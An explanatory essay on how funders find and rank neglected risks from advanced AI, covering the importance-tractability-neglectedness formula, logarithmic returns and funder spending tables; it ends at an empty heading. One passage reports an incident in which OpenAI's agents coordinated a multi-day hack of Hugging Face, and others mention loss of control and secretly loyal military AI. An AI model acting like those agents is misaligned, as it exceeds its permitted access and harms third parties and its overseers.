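# How funders find and prioritise neglected risks from advanced AI

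## What is a neglected AI risk, and who looks for one?

Foundations, donor advisers and governments pay for work on the risks of advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier, up to systems that could do most human cognitive work. They cannot pay for everything, and much of what they would like to pay for does not exist yet. One example is better router software, which could help a company notice and block attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, lists this software among the "massive gaps" that remain after ten years of grants. The list also includes better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, and policy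 work in important countries that funders have so far passed over. According to the post, the main reason for the gaps is that funders receive no promising applications for most of the things they want done.

A neglected problem is one that now receives few resources. Neglect alone does not make a risk worth working on, since informed people may have looked at it and judged it minor. The term "gap" is narrower and means useful work that nobody is doing. Funders care about neglect mainly because it affects marginal value, the good that the next dollar or worker does. This is why the usual scoring formula combines neglect with importance and tractability.

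### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes researchers are ready to work on a neglected risk and lack only money. When Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, launched its *Digital Sentience Fund*, it reported about $2.5 million of vetted but unfunded projects on whether AI systems could have experiences.

The same field also lacks people. By July 2026 Longview was offering grants of $50,000 to $2 million and one- and two-year fellowships for work on it, and its *Request for Proposals* named the small number of people working on the topic as the main bottleneck. Longview judged that research on which features go with sentience should be at least ten times larger. If funders only paid for more projects, they would mostly compete for the same few researchers, so part of the call paid for students and professionals to move into the field.

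A risk can be neglected because no organisation is working on it, even when money and capable people are available. The router software seems to be an example. Coefficient Giving argues more generally in *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders, that AI until recently had nothing comparable to aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators, or to finance's independent auditors and deposit insurance. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking adds in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many possible founders already work at the leading AI companies.

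Other work needs authority that no charity has. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society's *AI security policy* points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. No US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are. The Center for a New American Security (2025) found that the White House's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has authority to act. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, no designated body coordinates the international response to an AI incident. A funder can pay for draft plans and exercises with officials, but someone in government still has to take on these duties.

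The explanation for a gap depends partly on who gives it. Coefficient Giving attributes most gaps to a lack of promising applications. But it also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, so the gap looks like a lack of money to the applicants it rejects.

### The families of risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,612 risks drawn from 65 existing classifications. Funders concerned with advanced AI mostly discuss a few broad categories of risk.

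The most familiar risk is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to carry out cyberattacks, develop weapons, commit fraud or spread disinformation. Loss of control can cause harm that nobody intended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

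Concentration of power means that a very small group makes the important decisions about the future. Anyone who seizes a government today needs many other people to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a group with a large enough AI workforce could seize power without that cooperation, for instance by training military systems to be secretly loyal to it. Great wealth, or control over what other people know, could also concentrate power, but more slowly.

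AI systems with different owners or goals can come into conflict when they have incentives to fight or collude. Even without hostile incentives, a failure in one system can spread to others closely connected to it.

Humans could gradually lose influence without a coup or a rogue machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people keep substantial wealth, through shares or a basic income, while human labour's share of national income falls towards zero. GDP grows, and markets serve AI-driven activity more and human preferences less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as their underlying assumption.

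The last family of risks concerns the AI systems themselves. If some of them can suffer, or have interests that matter morally, people could wrong them on a large scale. But Longview Philanthropy also warns of economic and psychological harm to humans who attribute moral status to systems that lack it.

These boundaries are loose. *New 80k problem profile*, which covers power concentration, counts gradual disempowerment among the dynamics that could cause it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses broader groupings, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The moral status of AI systems does not obviously fit any of these, so a funder who used them as a checklist could miss it before scoring any risks.

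### Neglected risks and neglected interventions

Loss of control is a well-known AI risk, but one way of reducing it, emergency preparedness, is neglected. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that loss of control appears in a California statute, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of some leading developers. Yet Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for analysing such incidents.

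Concentration of power is closer to the reverse case, because more is spent on work that reduces the risk than on work labelled as addressing it. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on AI-driven concentration of power. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. But some of the measures it recommends, such as audits of a model's hidden objectives and better security inside AI companies, also protect against loss of control or theft, and people fund them for those reasons.

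How neglected a problem looks depends on how one defines it. A great many people in governments, courts and civil society work against concentrated power in general, but only a few dozen work on concentrated power driven by AI. The narrower definition is defensible here, because courts and elections may not restrain a group that no longer needs human workers. Still, almost any problem looks neglected if defined narrowly enough, so a funder has to check how much of it existing work under other names already covers.

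A funder who ranks only whole risks will pass over emergency preparedness, because it falls under loss of control, which already looks crowded. Ranking only interventions leaves out any risk for which nobody has yet developed a remedy.

### Who sets the priorities

Coefficient Giving is the dominant foundation. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it finds most of its grants through its own research. Donor advisers such as Longview research where other people should give. Another adviser, Founders Pledge, chose four areas in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*: global resilience, government capacity, coordination among the major players, and technical safety research. It then recommended one organisation for each. Pooled funds combine money from several donors, and some specialise in small or urgent grants.

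Governments and their institutes also set priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), available on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, arranges research priorities by policy area. Much of the analysis comes from researchers who work for clients and sponsors, such as those at RAND, a non-profit research institute. Bengio and colleagues gather evidence for governments but deliberately make no specific policy recommendations, leaving the ranking to the reader.

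Few people work for private AI safety funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which is based partly on guesses from public information, lists eleven funders with roughly 110 full-time staff between them, about 70 at Coefficient Giving. The funders' interests differ. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, while Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours off-switches, speed limits and other restrictions on AI. A risk that interests none of these few people may get no private funding.

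Many of these people come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Academics in Oxford named it in 2011. The movement overlaps with the existential-risk community, which studies threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. That community's early centres for AI were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace how the two groups came together and supplied the field with much of its money and vocabulary.

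The habit of choosing causes by research comes from that movement, and it was unusual. Tuna recalled in an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that most people advised her and Moskovitz to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far". But the shared background has a drawback. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is close to a monoculture. In a monoculture, several funders can agree without having checked one another's reasoning. Coefficient Giving now keeps some distance from the label. The Next Web reported its chief executive as saying that the movement's name carries "a lot of baggage".

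### Why these risks resist ranking

A charity that distributes bed nets can run a trial in which some villages get nets and others do not, then compare the number of malaria cases. Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction, which could not be undone, and there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. If no catastrophe comes, it is hard to tell which grant, if any, prevented it. Grantmakers therefore have to rely on indirect signs of progress, and Campos and Schiff observe that the signs grantmakers trust often depend on the strategy they already believe in.

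They give the example of a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Critics hold that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the sum elsewhere or a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. They disagree about counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the two sides disagree even about whether the grant did good or harm.

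Deep uncertainty usually means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or how to value the outcomes. AI risks involve all three disagreements. Experts' views of loss of control range from implausible to likely enough to take seriously, according to a summary of the Bengio report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *New 80k problem profile* describes people who agree that concentration of power is a danger but disagree about how it would come about; some chiefly fear the head of an AI company, others a head of state. It is unclear how to value outcomes for digital minds, because no reliable test shows whether they can be harmed.

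Data exist for parts of the problem. Slattery and colleagues cite a database of more than 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. There is now some evidence on loss of control too. Coefficient Giving mentions an independent investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators can learn from such an incident how a failure unfolds and which safeguards failed, but not how likely a catastrophe is, let alone how that likelihood compares with that of a slow loss of human influence. A slow loss might produce no identifiable incident at all, so a funder who relied only on incident records would favour risks that do.

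### The stages of an exercise

In outline, a prioritisation exercise starts with someone listing the candidate risks, measuring the attention each one gets and judging how much good further work would do. The funder then chooses what to fund, pays for it and later reviews the result. Several organisations have already taken the possible moral status of AI systems through most of these steps.

The database compiled by Slattery and colleagues can serve as a list of candidate neglected risks. Its 24 subdomains include "AI welfare and rights". They built it by searching the academic literature, consulting experts and following up references, so it contains only risks that somebody had already classified. The share of documents that mention a risk is also a rough measure of the attention it receives. AI welfare appears in 3% of the documents, or about two of the 65, compared with 48% for AI systems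 that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

Whether a risk looks neglected can depend on whether one counts documents or entries. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in only 5% of the documents, while false or misleading information appears in 37%, yet each makes up 3% of all entries in the database. Evidently a few documents treat interactions between AI systems at length. Neither count measures how much money goes towards addressing a risk.

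Judging value is harder, partly because a neglected risk offers little past work to judge from. The 80,000 Hours article *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* kept the issue off the list of top problems because it was an emerging challenge "without a full field devoted to it", but argued that, for people with the right skills, work on it might still compete with work on the top problems. 80,000 Hours had the same difficulty with concentration of power, because so few people had tried anything that nobody could say what works.

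Longview decided to go ahead and set up a Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders. It then opened the 2026 call, in which it asked applicants what they would do without the money. Other funders take the stages in a different order. A funder that waits for applications may first learn of a risk when someone proposes to work on it, while one that practises active grantmaking designs a project first and then looks for someone to run it.

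When funders review a grant, they need to check whether the risk is still neglected as well as how the grantee is doing, because attention shifts. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, the Longview officer who announced the consortium wrote that the area had seemed seriously overlooked for years but now had growing interest. As evidence, the officer cited the model card in which the AI company Anthropic described its new Claude 4 models, which spent 22 of its 123 pages on their possible moral status. By the time of its 2026 call, Longview Philanthropy could also cite Anthropic and Google DeepMind hiring people to work on such questions within the past year. A count of the field made before those hires would already mislead a funder.

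## When is neglect a reason to fund something?

The usual reason to expect the next dollar to do more good in a neglected area is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective at improving health, but 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats it as an unlikely top choice for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pay for so much of it.

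### From a checklist to a formula

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It began with an informal checklist, comparing causes by their importance, their tractability and the attention they already received. All else equal, it preferred causes that others passed over. "Tractable" usually meant only that progress looked easy.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. His formula for the good done per dollar resembled the checklist and gave tractability a precise mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours published its own framework in an article by Robert Wiblin, which it dates to April 2016. It first scored tractability, which it calls solvability, by qualitative judgement. It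 later redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

The derivation is short. Let S be the value of solving a problem completely, and let f(r) be the fraction of it that total spending r solves, so that f lies between 0 and 1. Spending r then does S × f(r) of good. If current spending is R, the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve at R:

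marginal value = S × f′(R)

Multiplying and dividing by R leaves the value unchanged but separates the slope into two parts:

marginal value = S × [R × f′(R)] × (1/R)

S is importance. The term in brackets is tractability, because a 1% rise in spending costs 0.01 × R dollars and solves a further 0.01 × R × f′(R) of the problem. The last term, one divided by current spending, is neglectedness. 80,000 Hours writes the same thing as three ratios whose units cancel: the good done per percentage of the problem solved, the percentage solved per percentage increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

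In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt conceded that this factorisation is mathematically trivial, but argued that its separate terms are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

### Logarithmic returns

The formula holds for any smooth curve, so it cannot by itself show that neglect is a reason to fund an area. If tractability were always lower in areas with less money, the lower tractability could cancel out the advantage of neglect.

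The standard way to prevent this is to assume logarithmic returns. If f(r) = a + b ln r over the relevant range, the slope at R is b/R, and the tractability term R × f′(R) equals b at every level of spending. Marginal value is then S × b/R, which halves whenever spending doubles. Each doubling solves the same share of the problem, b × ln 2, or about 0.69b.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) and a companion essay explain why many fields might have logarithmic returns. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and a problem's difficulty is unrelated to how much good solving it does. If the difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there are about as many problems that cost around $10 million each as problems that cost around $1 million. Solving the more expensive group takes ten times as much money and does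 about the same amount of good. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

Returns can be roughly logarithmic even when researchers do not know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which people worked on all of them at once. Doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

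The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as would happen if returns were logarithmic. US approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. He also cites a result from Roland Wagner-Döbler that fits less well. In mature scientific fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in young fields it grew with the square root. It is unclear how well a count of contributors tracks progress, but the square-root pattern may be more relevant to neglected AI risks because most work on them is young.

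### Two areas with $10 million and $400 million

Suppose two equally important areas receive $10 million and $400 million a year, and each doubling of spending on either would solve 10% of its problem. An extra $1 million would then solve about 1.4% of the less-funded area's problem and about 0.036% of the better-funded area's. The next dollar would do forty times as much good in the less-funded area, because the other already receives forty times as much money.

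A fortyfold difference is less decisive than it sounds. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores, so this difference comes to 3.2 points. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when the totals differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100, and regards a difference of 3 or less as a close call.

The advantage also shrinks as funders act on it, and disappears once the smaller area receives $400 million too. A funder with less than $390 million to give would therefore put all of it into the smaller area, and one with more would divide the rest between the two. If the larger area were forty times as important, neither would have an advantage at the start.

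Cotton-Barratt separates two meanings of "priority" that people often confuse. Absolute priority is how much the world should spend on a problem in total, and marginal priority is how much good extra spending would do now. Under logarithmic returns, the best division of the world's money gives each area a share proportional to S × b, regardless of what it receives today. Climate change could deserve a very large share and still be a poor place for the next dollar. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for anyone with a much better approach to climate change than the usual ones.

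A difference in tractability can outweigh a fortyfold difference in spending only if doubling the spending in the smaller area would solve 2.5% or less of its problem. Doubling the spending in the larger area would have to solve forty times that share, and it cannot solve more than 100%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* extends this reasoning to problems in general. If doubling the resources typically has a 10% chance of solving a problem, then a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The post argues that few of the problems people seriously consider are that hard. The exceptions are problems that nobody knows how to begin on, such as teleportation, and those where progress does not grow logarithmically with resources.

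The shape of the curve matters a lot. The table compares the same two areas under different assumptions, with the same curve for both in each case.

| Share of the problem solved grows with | Value of the next dollar at spending R | The $10 million area compared with the $400 million area |
|---|---|---|
| the logarithm of spending | proportional to 1/R | 40 times as good |
| the square root of spending | proportional to 1/√R | about 6 times as good |
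| spending itself | constant | equally good |
| the square of spending | proportional to R | one fortieth as good |

If returns in young fields follow a square root, as Wagner-Döbler's counts suggest, neglect is worth 1.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale instead of 3.2. The comparison would then be well within what 80,000 Hours would regard as a close call.

### Thresholds and increasing returns

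Now suppose that work in the smaller area achieves nothing until spending reaches $50 million a year, perhaps because it needs a secure laboratory and a full team. An extra $1 million takes spending from $10 million to $11 million and achieves nothing, while in the larger area it still solves 0.036% of the problem. The larger area now ranks higher, although the smaller one is just as important and neglected as before.

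The comparison reverses again for a funder who can pay the whole shortfall. Suppose reaching $50 million solves as much of the problem as the logarithmic curve would over the same range. The missing $40 million then solves about 23% of the smaller problem, compared with about 1.4% of the larger one. A funder with $1 million should therefore ask whether others will supply the remaining $39 million, and whether its own grant makes that more likely.

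COVID-19 vaccines were a real case of this kind. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have appreciably raised the chance of vaccinating billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could. Early spending is sometimes worthwhile because it attracts more funding, but in this case far more money was coming anyway.

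The vaccine case was unusual because everyone could see roughly where the threshold lay. Suppose instead that a problem yields nothing until someone solves it, and that the cost of solving it is equally likely to fall within any of the ten doublings between $10 million and about $10 billion. Each doubling of spending in that range then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The expected returns are again logarithmic, with the same b as in the worked example, even though the actual returns will be all or nothing. This explains the comment's term for logarithmic returns, an "ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure.

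Knowing part of the cost undermines that assumption. The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, describes a task of radically unknown difficulty that includes a predictable, repetitive part costing 1,000 units. Any sum below 1,000 has no chance of completing the task. A funder should therefore look for fixed costs before relying on a neglectedness score.

80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas. It accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, and thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations. Increasing returns must also end at some point, since a problem can't be more than fully solved. This reply is less reassuring for some AI risks, where the whole area has only a handful of organisations or none.

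There is also not much to push a charitable field past the stage of increasing returns. A company whose costs fall as it grows can borrow, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until growth stops helping. A charity whose costs fall in the same way has to find donors who notice and respond, and many donors don't. An area could therefore stay below its threshold for years, looking both neglected and hopeless.

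### Why not estimate the marginal value directly?

Some critics within effective altruism consider the three factors an unnecessary step. A funder wants to know S × f′(R), and anyone who can fill in all three factors already knows it. Someone who believes that doubling a $10 million field would solve 10% of its problem is already committed to the view that the next $1 million would solve about 1.4%. The critics would rather estimate what a particular grant will achieve. A donor who knows what a bed net costs and how many deaths it prevents doesn't need to look up the world's malaria budget or assume anything about diminishing returns.

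80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible where the data exist and the outcomes are comparable. It developed its framework for cases where those conditions don't hold, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. Much of the work on AI risks is of this kind. Few people could say by what percentage $1 million would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it may be easier to say what the field could do with twice its present staff.

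The critics can answer that both judgements rest on the same guess about what it would take to solve the problem. That seems right, and dividing an estimate into parts adds no information, but it lets a funder inspect each part and then convert the result back into something more concrete. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a total of 28 points means that one extra worker reduces existential risk by 0.001%. A funder who finds this implausible has reason to doubt at least one of the scores. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on these absolute figures and uses the scores mainly to compare problems.

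In practice, people tend to use the two methods in sequence. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes how they first rank problems by the three factors, then look for good interventions within the top-ranked ones. Rough scores are adequate for deciding where to look. For a grant of several million dollars, the critics have the better case, because by then funders have a specific plan and budget to assess. Funders can still miss an excellent project if it addresses a low-ranking problem.

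### Counting neglect twice

The informal checklist also makes it easy to count neglectedness twice. If "tractable" means that an extra dollar achieves a lot, low spending has already raised the tractability score, because the easy work remains to be done. In the worked example, an extra $1 million solves forty times as large a share of the smaller problem. A funder who calls that tractability and then multiplies by the fortyfold difference in spending will conclude that the smaller area is 1,600 times better.

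The solution is to measure tractability by the progress that a proportional increase in resources would bring, as Cotton-Barratt and 80,000 Hours now do. People who assign the scores still have to keep to this definition, which takes some discipline because "tractable" in ordinary speech means roughly what it meant on the old checklist.

Funders can make a related error by overlooking work done under other names. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people who set out to solve the problem, and adjusts for everything else by lowering the tractability score. It gives the example of ageing. Few institutes study the causes of ageing as such, but most of the progress probably comes from the much larger field of biomedical research. Suppose an AI risk receives $10 million of direct spending, while work under other headings does as much for it as another $90 million would. The next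 dollar then adds to the equivalent of $100 million, so a funder who counts only direct spending and forgets to lower the tractability score will overrate that dollar's value tenfold.

### Splitting a problem until it looks neglected

One objection to measuring neglectedness as one divided by spending is that it grows without limit as spending approaches zero. Suppose helping any poor person is equally cost-effective. If we define helping one person who receives no aid as its own problem, that problem is infinitely neglected, even though helping this person does exactly as much good as helping any other poor person.

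The full formula does not lead to that conclusion. When R is zero, doubling it adds nothing, so tractability is also zero, and zero times infinity has no definite value. The original expression, S × f′(R), is still finite. The absurd score comes only from dividing importance by spending and assuming tractability is the same everywhere. That assumption comes from the logarithmic curve, which cannot hold all the way down to zero.

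Splitting a problem evenly doesn't change the value of the next dollar spent on it. Suppose a problem that receives $100 million is divided into ten equal and independent parts with $10 million each. Every part is a tenth as important and ten times as neglected, so the two changes cancel out.

If funding is split unevenly, so that a part with a tenth of the problem's importance receives only $1 million, the next dollar there does ten times as much good as the average for the whole problem would suggest. The part may really be neglected, as emergency preparedness could be within the loss-of-control problem. Or it may only look neglected because general spending on the problem already serves it.

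80,000 Hours acknowledges that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. The remedy is to compare problems of similar breadth, and to define each problem the same way when estimating its importance and the spending on it. 80,000 Hours also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, which keeps very narrow problems from scoring arbitrarily high.

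### What other funders may know

Low spending can also be a sign that a problem doesn't deserve much money. Suppose all funders agreed on how important and tractable each area was, and moved money to wherever the next dollar did the most good. They would stop when S × b/R was the same everywhere, and spending would then be proportional to S × b. The area with $10 million would have a fortieth of the other's budget because it was a fortieth as promising. Areas with no money would be those where even the first dollar did less good than it would elsewhere. A funder would then gain nothing by picking neglected areas, and could end up with the worst ones.

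Defenders of neglectedness say funders should consider it only after importance and tractability. If two areas are equal on both and returns diminish, money does more good in the one with less funding. But a funder has only its own estimates of importance and tractability. If other people had better information, their reluctance to spend is evidence that those estimates are too high. The area that scores highest on a long list is also especially likely to rank first because of an error.

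How much neglect counts in an area's favour depends on how likely it is that others looked at the area carefully. Suppose the next dollar does equal good in both areas if they did, but forty times as much good in the smaller area if they did not. If a funder thinks the two cases equally likely, the next dollar does about twenty times as much good in the smaller area on average. If the chance that the others failed to look is only 10%, it does about five times as much. A funder can therefore respect other people's judgement and still favour the neglected area, as long as there is a fair chance that they never considered it.

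The calculation leaves out the possibility that other funders looked at the work and decided it would do harm. Critics of the grant to OpenAI would say that some money for AI safety has done harm. Funders may also have stayed away because there was nothing to fund. In another comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, the commenter describes investigating adaptation to extreme heat and ruling it out as an area for giving after failing to find a single organisation working on it. This may be decisive for a donor who can only fund existing organisations. A funder that can recruit founders might see an opening, though it would have to count the cost and time of building an organisation.

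Private funding for AI risks is far from an ideal market in which every funder has considered every opportunity. Only a few people make the decisions, and their lack of spending on a risk is weak evidence against funding work on it if none of them has ever considered it. It is much stronger evidence if one of them studied the risk for months and turned it down. A newcomer can often find out which happened by asking.

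### When low spending is good evidence

80,000 Hours says neglect is a useful sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It thinks such reasons are common because it sees society's ways of doing good as far from efficient.

Neglect can be a reason to fund something when a donor's values differ from those of other funders. Suppose other funders spend sensibly by their own standards but give some benefit a tenth of the weight that the donor gives it. They will stop funding it when, by the donor's standards, the next dollar would still do ten times as much good as they think. 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to future generations, whose interests it believes society greatly undervalues. The same would hold for a donor who takes the possible interests of AI systems seriously. A donor who doubts that AI systems have any interests would not have this reason to fund work on them,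 so two funders can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same low spending.

Neglect can be a good reason to fund something when it comes from a blind spot, because people can share a value and still overlook a way of serving it, without ever having judged the work worthless. 80,000 Hours expects academics to neglect new fields and questions that fall between two disciplines. For example, preparing for a loss-of-control emergency requires people who understand AI systems and people who have run disaster responses, and few careers combine the two.

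Other funders have had little time to react to new problems, so low spending on them is weaker evidence of a considered judgement. Early grants also have value of information, since they may show that a problem is easier than people thought. However, returns in a young field may be closer to the square root of spending, which weakens the case for favouring neglected areas. Other funders may also be about to spend more. If spending in the $10 million area will reach $100 million by the time a new project gets going, while the larger area stays at $400 million, the smaller area's advantage will shrink from forty times to four. A funder should use the spending it expects when the project starts, even though current spending is easier to find.

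Weak incentives are perhaps the most durable reason to fund a neglected problem, because they remain after people notice the problem. 80,000 Hours recommends asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good would solve a problem, and how likely someone else is to step in. An AI company has a reason to pay for better security even if no charity does, because it loses something valuable when a thief copies its model weights. It has much less reason to pay for a body that coordinates the international response to AI incidents, since most of the benefit would go to others.

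## How is existing attention to AI risks counted?

To judge how neglected each AI risk is, a funder needs a figure for what it already receives, but nobody keeps official accounts. Funders usually rely instead on a landscape map, a systematic list of who works on what in a field. The map-maker chooses categories, lists the people and organisations working in each, and estimates their money, staff or publications. The map-maker then puts the results in a grid, perhaps with risks down the side and kinds of work across the top. A cell with little or nothing in it is a possible gap.

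Attention can be counted in money, papers or staff, and each measure favours a different kind of work. Money is the easiest to compare across categories, but many donors keep their grants private. Papers are public, but a charity that drafts bills or briefs officials may never publish one. Staff counts include such charities but rely on guesses about how people divide their time.

### Drawing the categories

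Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, and a map-maker defines a gap as any category that receives less than 5% of the money. The table sorts the same spending in three ways.

| Map | Categories | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Two risks | Loss of control $60 million; misuse $40 million | None |
| Five kinds of work | Alignment research $45 million; monitoring of AI systems $13 million; emergency preparedness $2 million; cyber misuse $22 million; biological misuse $18 million | Emergency preparedness |
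| Alignment research split into ten methods | Ten methods at $4.5 million each; the other four categories unchanged | Emergency preparedness and all ten methods |

Low spending on emergency preparedness does not show up on the coarsest map, while the finest map adds ten gaps even though spending is unchanged. A fixed cut-off therefore means little unless the reader knows how many categories there are. The AI Risk Repository, an MIT database compiled by Slattery and colleagues, has 24 subdomains, so an even split would give each about 4% of the entries. Interactions between AI systems account for 3%, which is close to that average.

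Categories also change between editions. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists 23 subdomains, while the current version has 24. Anyone comparing two editions could mistake a change in the classification for a change in attention.

### The main funders

Manifund, an online platform where people post public funding proposals, publishes the best-known overview of AI safety funding, the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its 1 November 2026 edition lists thirteen funders with about 140 full-time staff, up from eleven funders and about 110 staff in July.

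| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
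| BlueDot Impact | almost 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Sum of the column | about 566 | about 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72% in the 2025 column to about 54%, or $1 billion, in the 2026 column, but part of the apparent fall comes from how Manifund filled in the table. Manifund counted Coefficient's published grants for 2025 and its plans for 2026. It also listed no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

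Coefficient's 54% share is uncertain because its $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. If $700 million of it went to AI, the share would be 45%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. On any of these assumptions, Coefficient directs about half the money or more, so a cell with little funding may reflect a single funder's decision.

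Some rows overlap, so the same dollar could be counted twice. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is also giving $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million. He provisionally offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools money from several donors. In 2025 Coefficient promised $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. The bulletin suggests that such repeats do not change the overall picture much. This seems right, since the repeated sums it mentions are small beside the total.

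Many entries are guesses. The July edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at $354 million by doubling the six-month rise of $177 million in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition gives $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The figure fell by $154 million because the bulletin used a different source, and nothing suggests that Longview's plans shrank.

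The table also omits some donors. The bulletin mentions several separately, including the chipmaker Nvidia, which has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK. Others do not appear at all. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, an entry in its grants database, records $450,000 over two years for meetings at which leading scientists discuss AI risks. A large general foundation can easily make such a grant without being seen as an AI safety funder.

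Working out which risks funders' money addresses requires data on individual grants, not just a list of funders. *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database that covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants at its launch in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. Users can break the money down by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. The database also includes lump-sum estimates. For example, it estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million in total but itemises only 9% of that, so users cannot sort the rest by risk.

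### The Dickens report

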